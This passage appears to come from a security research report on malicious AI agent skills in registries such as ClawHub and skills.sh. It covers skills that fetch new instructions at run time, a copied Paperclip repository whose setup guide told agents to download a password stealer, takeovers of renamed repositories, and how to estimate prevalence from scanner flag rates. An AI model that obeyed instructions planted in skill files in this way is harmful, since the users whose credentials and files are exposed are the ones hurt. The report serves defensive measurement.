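Revisions tend to come in bursts. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, studied 84,200 skills with at least four commits (saved changes). The next commit came within a week in 83.1% of cases, and only 6.0% of the gaps were longer than a month. These figures don't describe a typical skill, because the study left out skills with fewer commits. But for a skill under active development, a monthly scan would miss many versions that people could have installed.

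### Instructions that a skill fetches at run time

Some skills download part of their code or instructions while they run. Snyk found that about 116 (2.9%) of ClawHub's skills do this, including 16 (21%) of the 76 skills it confirmed as malicious. It did not confirm the other 100 or so as malicious.

One example is the heartbeat skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent runs the skill every few hours without supervision. Following its instructions, the agent checks the latest version number on Moltbook's server and, if the number is new, downloads two instruction files and overwrites the ones on the user's computer. (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that the download happens on every run, but in the instructions they print, it depends on the version number.) Whoever controls the server also sets the version number, so they could give new instructions to every user's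 agent within hours, without review by a registry. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present this as a risk and don't report that anyone has abused it.

Scanning the published files again doesn't help here, because the files and their hash haven't changed. A repeated scan would have to follow the addresses in the skill, save whatever they return and compare it with the previous copy. Even then, it would show only what the server sent to the scanner at that moment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to put everything a skill needs in its own folder and leave updates to the registry, which at least gives the registry a chance to check them.

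### Harmful code added after the listing

An author can also publish a harmless skill, wait for people to install it, and then add the attack. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 case in which somebody copied the entire repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub account with a similar name. The copied skills then appeared on skills.sh.

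| Date | Event | State of the skill files |
|---|---|---|
| July 5 | skills.sh shows the first installs | Clean |
| July 6 | Malicious code enters the copied application | Clean |
| July 11 | A malicious setup guide appears in seven places | Malicious |
| August 2 | skills.sh and GitHub remove the skills and repositories | Gone |

A scanner would have been right to pass these skills on July 5. Six days later, the setup guide included a command for agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and keys. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and an agent opened the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. A scanner that reads only SKILL.md would have missed the command.

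Scanning the whole repository could have flagged it on July 6, before the skills themselves changed. Holzbauer and colleagues check whether a skill fits its repository, but their check would probably have given these skills a good codebase score, because the repository was a copy of the project they were written for.

skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. Zenity Labs warns that these are not unique users and that the number of victims is unknown.

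The same account also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed malicious for 22 days. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the packages contained the password-stealing code itself and the skills contained only an instruction to download it. Still, apparently nobody was checking edits to skills already listed on skills.sh as quickly as researchers were checking new PyPI packages.

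### Repositories that change hands

An attacker can also take over a skill whose author did nothing malicious. SkillsDirectory and skills.sh send installation tools to GitHub for the files. If an author renames their GitHub account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, but the old username becomes available. Someone else may then be able to register it and put their own files at the old address. GitHub prevents this only for repositories that have had enough downloads.

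Holzbauer and colleagues looked for such repositories by registering the available usernames themselves, without creating any repositories, so that the redirects kept working. They found seven that a stranger could have taken over. These contained 121 listed skills, 77 on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory, or about 0.1% of the listings on the two sites. The true number is probably higher, because they tested only repositories with at least five stars. (Nobody can automate the registration of GitHub accounts, so they had to do it by hand.)

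Most of these skills had few users, with a median of 25 downloads on skills.sh, although one skill had 2,032. The study reports no actual takeovers, and the researchers have kept the usernames so that nobody else can use them. They also told the registries about the problem and recommended hosting the files directly, as ClawHub does.

After a takeover, the skill would keep its address in the index and its install count. A scanner that skips addresses it has checked before would miss the new files.

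### What the registries check now

In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. According to The Hacker News (2026), ClawHub computes a SHA-256 hash of each skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, VirusTotal analyses the files with a tool called Code Insight. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also scans all active skills again every day.

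Nobody can change a ClawHub release after it is published, so scanning it again gives a new result only if VirusTotal's verdict has changed, for instance because an antivirus company has since identified one of the files as malware. Rescanning is useful, but it doesn't cover anything the skill fetches from elsewhere.

ClawHub has added more checks since then. OpenClaw's *Security audits* lists SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard, VirusTotal and a risk analysis. AI-Infra-Guard passes its evidence to an overall review and can't block a skill by itself. ClawHub also rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, because the current version of AI-Infra-Guard can't inspect them. Users can report skills, and authors who think ClawHub wrongly flagged their skill can ask OpenClaw for a new scan.

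Updates are a harder problem for skills.sh, because authors make them on GitHub. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) proposes treating every update as a new submission, with fresh checks of its origin, dependencies and permissions before it replaces the old version. An index would then have to keep its own copy of each skill and give users that copy until the new version passed. Holzbauer and colleagues also call for fixed copies of this kind.

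Repeated scans are affordable. The repository check by Holzbauer and colleagues cost $0.0097 per skill, or $0.0021 when the language model could reuse text it had already processed. At those prices, checking a million skills would cost $2,100 to $9,700, and later scans would cost less if they covered only skills whose files had changed.

Malicious skills still get past registries' security checks. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a scan of about 150,000 skills from seven registries, in which reviewers confirmed 400 of 620 flagged skills as malicious. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed skills on ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, which all claimed to do security checks. We can't calculate the checks' failure rate from this, because we don't know how many malicious skills they stopped. ClawHub has since added scanners. In June 2026, a harmless test skill from the security company AIR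 passed several scanners, as Constantin reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026).

### How long malicious skills stay up

There appear to be no systematic figures on how long malicious skills stay up, only individual cases. In the best documented cases, most of the delay came before anyone reported the skill. The copied Paperclip skills were malicious for 22 days but disappeared within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Liu, Chen and colleagues write of a "three-month undetected window" for their 157 skills. That is roughly the time between the format's launch and their crawl, so it is better read as a maximum than as a typical duration. The registries then removed most of the 157 within 30 days.

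Attackers sometimes publish a variant of a malicious skill soon after the original disappears. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a malicious skill called clawhub, with 7,743 downloads, that a Snyk researcher identified on February 2. It disappeared from ClawHub on February 3, and another researcher found a renamed variant later that day. Blocking the original's name or exact hash doesn't stop such variants.

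Copies elsewhere can also remain online after the original is removed. In November, AIR reported on a campaign that had been spreading fake versions of popular coding skills since July. The attacker's original account was gone, but 487 public repositories still carried the malware on November 26, according to AIR's count in ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Of these, 413 were forks, and a crawl based on GitHub's code search would miss most of them. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that one copy had passed three security scans and was still on skills.sh.

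Removing a skill from a registry leaves it on the computers of people who have already installed it. They have to delete it themselves, as TechRadar reported about the Paperclip case in *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

All of these cases involve skills that somebody eventually found. A malicious skill that nobody has found yet has no removal date, so an average lifetime based on removed skills would be too short.

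### What to record at each scan

Suppose a researcher finds the currency skill through an index and scans it twice, a week apart. With invented values, the records might look like this:

| Fetch date | June 1 | June 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Version given by the author** | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Hash of all files** | `9f3a…` | `41c7…` |
| **GitHub account** | Original author | Original author |
| **External addresses** | Exchange-rate service | Exchange-rate service and one new address |
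| **Hash of fetched instructions or code** | None | `c05e…` |
| **Scanner version** | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Removal date and reason** | | |

The version number is the same on both dates, but the hash shows that somebody has edited the files, and the researcher can start by checking the new address. A version number can also change when the skill hasn't really changed. *Inside the Skill Market* found that some ClawHub skills with many versions had just been released repeatedly without any real changes. The version number is still worth recording, but only the hash shows whether the files are identical.

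If the skill is missing on June 15, the researcher should record that date and, if possible, the reason, such as deletion by the author or removal by the registry. The researcher can still examine the copies from June 1 and June 8, but would have no copies of a skill that disappeared before the first crawl. With enough such records, researchers could test whether skills that disappear are malicious more often than those that stay.

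The scanner version matters because scanners change as well as skills. Running the new scanner on the old files would isolate the scanner's effect, since the files would be the same in both scans. Any difference between the new scanner's results on the old and new files would then come from the skills. For example, this test would show how much of the drop in VirusTotal's flag rate on ClawHub came from changed verdicts on the same files.

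### Following the same skills over time

No published study appears to have followed a fixed set of public skills and recorded which became malicious. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared old and new versions of the same skills, but they studied how revisions affect an agent's work rather than its security.

Huang and colleagues ran two scanners on the files before and after each of 876 commits intended to improve a skill's security. The table shows the number of commits after which a scanner reported fewer, the same number of, or more problems of high or critical severity.

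| Scanner | Fewer | Same | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 133 (15.2%) | 633 (72.3%) | 110 (12.5%) |
| Snyk | 95 (10.8%) | 717 (81.8%) | 64 (7.3%) |

With Cisco's scanner, findings increased almost as often as they decreased, and chance could explain the difference. Huang and colleagues see a gap between what skill authors intended and what they achieved. Some of the fixes may have failed, but a scanner that missed the original problem can't detect that it was fixed. New safety instructions can also trigger a rule, as in the skill at Workloft that quoted an attack to warn about it. A rise in findings between two scans is therefore weak evidence that a skill's author has turned malicious.

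Liu, Chen and colleagues say they plan to track agent platforms over time. Such a study would probably have to be very large to measure how often clean skills turn malicious. If this happened to 1 in 10,000 skills a year, following 100,000 skills for a year would reveal only about 10 cases, and one campaign like the Paperclip copies could account for most of them.

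## Turning flags into a prevalence rate

A scan produces a flag rate, which is the share of skills that the scanner reports. To get from that to prevalence, we need to know how often the scanner is wrong and what the study counts. Here are nine published rates that people often quote as if they measured the same thing:

| Rate | Study and date | Denominator | What it counts | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
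| **46.8%** | Holzbauer and colleagues, March 2026 | ClawHub skills (total not stated) | "Suspicious" verdicts from the site's scanners | None |
| **36.8%** | Snyk, February 2026 | 3,984 ClawHub skills | Findings of any severity | Unfinished human review |
| **26.1%** | Liu, Wang and colleagues, December 2025 | 31,132 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Any of 14 risky patterns | Language model, tested on 200 skills |
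| **13.4%** | Snyk, February 2026 | 3,984 ClawHub skills | Critical findings | Unfinished human review |
| **11.9%** | Koi, February 2026 | 2,857 ClawHub skills | Malicious skills | One researcher |
| **5.2%** | Liu, Wang and colleagues, December 2025 | The same 31,132 skills | High-severity patterns | Language model, with 87 skills reviewed by hand |
| **1.9%** | Snyk, February 2026 | 3,984 ClawHub skills | Malicious skills | Unfinished human review |
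| **0.52%** | Holzbauer and colleagues, March 2026 | 2,887 skill and repository pairs, all flagged by two scanners | Suspicious repositories | Language model, with 20 repositories sampled by hand |
| **0.16%** | Liu, Chen and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 entries on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Malicious skills | Test run and two reviewers |

Rates from the same scan are easy to compare. In Snyk's scan, only about one in twenty skills with a finding had been confirmed as malicious when the company published its results. In the scan that produced the 26.1% rate, a fifth of the flagged skills had a high-severity pattern.

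Among the studies' figures, only 11.9%, 1.9% and 0.16% are rates of malicious skills. The first two cover the same registry at about the same time, and they differ mainly because Snyk had not finished its review. The 0.16% covers other registries, so it doesn't contradict them. It is closer to the results of two later searches of large, mixed collections. *MalSkills* confirmed 400 malicious skills among about 150,000, or 0.27%, and Etteib and colleagues found 0.10%. These two rates and the 0.16% are minimums.

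The 46.8%, 36.8% and 26.1% come from scanners that check for different things, so we can't conclude from the first two that ClawHub got worse between February and March. We can't compare the 0.52% with any of the others, because its denominator contains only flagged skills.

### Correcting for the scanner's errors

Suppose a share $\pi$ of the skills in a collection is vulnerable, and a scanner has recall $R$ and specificity $S$. It correctly flags $\pi R$ of the collection and wrongly flags $(1-\pi)(1-S)$, so the flag rate $f$ is

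$$f = \pi R + (1-\pi)(1-S)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{f + S - 1}{R + S - 1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues applied it to their 26.1%, with the recall of 82.5% and specificity of 94.2% from their validation:

$$\pi = \frac{0.261 + 0.942 - 1}{0.825 + 0.942 - 1} \approx 0.265$$

The corrected rate is 26.5%, almost the same as the flag rate, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. At that rate, the scanner would miss about 1,440 vulnerable skills and wrongly flag about 1,330 others. This balance depends on the share of skills that are vulnerable. If only 5% were, the same scanner would flag 9.6%, nearly twice the true rate.

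The recall and specificity are themselves estimates, from 63 vulnerable and 137 benign skills. The uncertainty in both carries through to the corrected rate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\pi) \approx \frac{\pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R) + (1-\pi)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(S)}{(R+S-1)^2}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ is $R(1-R)/63$ and $\mathrm{Var}(S)$ is $S(1-S)/137$. The 95% margin is about 5 points either way, so the interval is roughly 21% to 31%.

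Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the same method but report 23.1% to 30.2% (rounded to 23% to 30%). Dividing by all 200 skills in both variances gives a margin of 3.6 points, which nearly matches theirs. They probably used the wrong denominators here, as they did for precision and recall.

The extra flagged skills in the validation sample also make specificity look too low, as well as recall too high. We can avoid this by working directly from what the reviewers found in each group. They judged 52 of the 60 flagged skills and 11 of the 140 unflagged skills to be vulnerable. Weighting these shares by the size of each group in the full collection gives

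$$0.261 \times \frac{52}{60} + 0.739 \times \frac{11}{140} \approx 0.284$$

or 28.4%, with an interval of about 24% to 32%. This is a little higher than 26.5%, but the sample is too small to tell the two apart.

The researchers also calculate that the rate would be 29.9% if every skill with an uncertain verdict counted as vulnerable, and they use this to help justify their range. But the correction should already cover these skills, because a vulnerable skill left uncounted due to an uncertain verdict is a miss and lowers the scanner's recall.

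To estimate how many skills are malicious rather than "vulnerable", we would need the scanner's recall and specificity for malice.

### Borrowing error rates from a benchmark

Most flag rates come without a validation on the same collection. Using error rates from a benchmark instead can produce badly wrong prevalence estimates, as the VirusTotal results in *MalSkillBench*, by Guo and colleagues, show.

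Of the benchmark's 3,944 malicious skills, 703 came from public repositories and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. A language model generated the other 3,214 by adding attacks to harmless skills. These attacks are spread roughly evenly across 108 combinations of method, behaviour and hiding place, so they include many that are rare in practice.

VirusTotal caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 from public repositories. The difference comes mostly from malware delivery, which accounts for 609 of the 703. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those 609 but only about 14% of the other 94. If malware delivery made up half of the attacks on a registry, VirusTotal would catch about 57% of all attacks there.

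In May, VirusTotal flagged about 8% of ClawHub's skills. With the benchmark's specificity of 99.9%, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives these results:

| Recall taken from | Recall | Corrected rate on ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| The full benchmark | 21.6% | 37% |
| The 703 skills from public repositories | 87.9% | 9% |

Neither result is credible, because the specificity estimate is unreliable as well. Guo and colleagues measured it on 4,000 popular skills that had passed ClawHub's security screening, which includes VirusTotal, so skills that VirusTotal wrongly flags were less likely to be in the test. If VirusTotal's true specificity on ClawHub were 92%, false alarms alone could account for the whole 8%, and the corrected rate would be zero.

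### When almost every skill is harmless

False alarms matter even more when the property is rare. Take a hypothetical registry with 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious. Suppose a scanner detects malice with the same recall and specificity that SkillScan has for vulnerabilities:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 132 | 5,790 | 5,922 |
| **Not flagged** | 28 | 94,050 | 94,078 |
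| **Total** | 160 | 99,840 | 100,000 |

Only about one in 45 flagged skills is malicious, and the flag rate of 5.9% is 37 times the true rate of malicious skills. The scan is still useful because reviewers can find 132 of the 160 malicious skills by reading only the flagged 6% of the registry.

The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true rate of 0.16% only if we know the specificity almost exactly. A test on 137 benign skills is far too small for that, because the true specificity could be anywhere from about 89% to 97%. At 97%, the corrected rate would be 3.7%, or 23 times the true rate, and at 89% it would be negative.

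The scanner would need a specificity of about 99.87% to raise no more false alarms than correct flags. Showing that it meets this level would require testing it on roughly 2,300 harmless skills with no false alarms.

Better scanners reduce the problem but don't remove it. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, trained a small language model to score how malicious a SKILL.md file is. They tested it on new attacks from sources that were also in its training data, and then on skills from sources it had never seen. They also tested GPT-5.5, without special training, on the same skills. This is how each would do on the hypothetical registry:

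| Scanner and test | Recall | False-positive rate | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen, familiar sources | 95.6% | 3.3% | 153 | 3,295 | 4.4% |
| SkillScreen, unfamiliar sources | 97.3% | 36.0% | 156 | 35,942 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5, first set of skills | 72.1% | 0.7% | 115 | 699 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5, second set of skills | 42.8% | 0.9% | 68 | 899 | 7% |

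SkillScreen's recall held up on unfamiliar sources, but its false-positive rate rose elevenfold. Part of the increase comes from an artificial set of 90 harmless skills, each with a nearly identical malicious twin. For example, the harmless version might run `df -h`, which shows free disk space, where the malicious one runs `rm -rf`, which deletes files. SkillScreen flagged all 90 harmless versions. It also flagged 17% to 30% of the 455 other harmless skills, depending on the training run. These mostly describe security tools, so the rate on an ordinary registry could be lower. Still, a specificity measured on one registry may be badly wrong for another.

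Human review avoids much of this problem. If people check every flag and make no mistakes, no false alarms remain, and the corrected rate is the confirmed rate divided by recall. In the hypothetical registry, that is 0.132% divided by 0.825, or 0.16%.

To correct the January study's 0.16% with the same calculation, we would need to know its recall, the share of malicious skills that its whole procedure found. If it found half, the true rate would be 0.32%, and if it found a tenth, 1.6%. Nobody has measured its recall on a random sample large enough to tell which is closer.

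### Skills, publishers and campaigns

All of these rates count skills, but one attacker can publish hundreds of skills. The 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected came from only 50 ClawHub accounts, and two of those published 569. These two accounts make up 81% of the total when counting skills but only 4% when counting accounts. Most of the skills also use the same method, with 607 (86.3%) telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite.

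The researchers' search method probably exaggerates this concentration. They started from public reports and looked for other skills by the same accounts, so they were likely to find most of what a prolific attacker had published. An attacker with a single unreported skill would have been much easier to miss.

Turning 50 malicious accounts into a rate would require the total number of accounts on ClawHub. Holzbauer and colleagues count 7,950 repository owners behind skills.sh but give no total for ClawHub. Even with that total, the rate would describe accounts rather than people, since one attacker can easily open several accounts.

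Counting campaigns would give a better idea of how many attackers there are, but somebody has to decide which skills belong together. *MaliciousSkillBench*, by Wang and colleagues, shows how much the count can change when a program groups similar skills. The researchers combined malicious skills from 11 public datasets:

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Records in the datasets | 8,414 |
| Distinct texts, ignoring minor formatting | 7,539 |
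| Distinct texts without conflicting labels | 7,505 |
| Structural families among those 7,505 | 4,575 |

(The conflicting labels belonged to 34 texts that appeared as malicious in one dataset and benign in another.)

To form the families, the program replaces details such as names and web addresses with placeholders and gives each pair of texts a similarity score. Shared three-word sequences count for 36% of the score and similar word frequencies for 28%. The rest comes from the layout, terms for risky behaviour, and how much of one text the other contains. The program links two skills if their score is at least 0.68.

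If skill A resembles B and B resembles C, all three join the same family, even if A and C have little in common. The researchers flagged 15 families for possible chaining of this kind, including the largest, which has 146 members. A language model also checked 72 pairs from within families and judged that every pair shared a template. It didn't check pairs from different families, so we don't know how many related skills the program failed to link.

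Wang and colleagues warn against treating each family as a separate campaign. Two attackers may copy the same template, and one attacker may use several. Most of the skills were made for research, and at most about 13% of the original records came from real registries. We therefore can't infer how many attacks are circulating from the 4,575 families.

A rate per family would also need to use all families as its denominator, not individual skills, because harmless skills have many copies too. If grouping reduced both counts by the same proportion, the rate wouldn't change.

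A single campaign can change the rate a lot. The January study found 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. The rate would have been 0.07% without the largest campaign and 0.25% with a second one of the same size. The usual margin of error gives a range of only 0.13% to 0.18%, because it assumes that malicious skills appear independently of one another. That range is much too narrow for predicting the rate in another month or on another registry.

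The denominator must also come from the same date as the count. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLite*, cite a March statement by Cisco that one campaign had planted over 800 skills on ClawHub, "roughly 20% of the registry". That implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, which was right for early February. But by the time of Koi's count of 824, the registry had grown so much that the share was at most 7.7%. Cisco's figure probably combines the later count with the earlier registry size.

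### From skills to installations

People install some skills far more often than others, so the percentage of skills that are malicious does not give a user's risk of installing one. Of the 62,219 skills on skills.sh for which Holzbauer and colleagues had scanner results, only 755 had more than 1,000 installs. If people chose skills at random, someone who installed 20 from the hypothetical registry would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one malicious skill.

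The share of installations that are malicious gives each skill a weight equal to its number of installs, $n_i$:

$$\text{malicious share of installs} = \frac{\sum_{\text{malicious}} n_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} n_i}$$

In the hypothetical registry, suppose each harmless skill has 200 installs on average. The result then depends on how popular the 160 malicious skills are:

| Average installs per malicious skill | Malicious share of installs |
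|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008% |
| 200 | 0.16% |
| 2,000 | 1.6% |

The rate per skill is 0.16% in every row, but the risk per installation varies by a factor of about 200. Attackers who impersonate popular brands are presumably trying to achieve the outcome in the bottom row.

The evidence on popularity is weak because it concerns flagged skills rather than malicious ones. On skills.sh, scanners flagged skills with more than 1,000 installs slightly less often than average. But they flagged 21.4% of skills in repositories with more than 1,000 stars, slightly above the 19.3% average.

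Install counts are also easy to distort. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, skills.sh adds a skill when somebody downloads it with the site's command-line tool and has usage reporting switched on. An attacker could run the tool repeatedly to make a skill look popular. A study that treated those installs as real would overestimate the risk to users. People who publish harmless skills can inflate their counts too, which would make malicious skills look like a smaller share of installs than they are. The counts also leave out users who switch off reporting.

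More useful data would show how many different users installed each version, and when. A researcher could then leave out people who installed a skill before it became malicious and never updated it. Registries could publish these figures as totals, without identifying anyone. Even then, an installation may cause no harm, because the agent may never use the skill or may refuse to follow its instructions.
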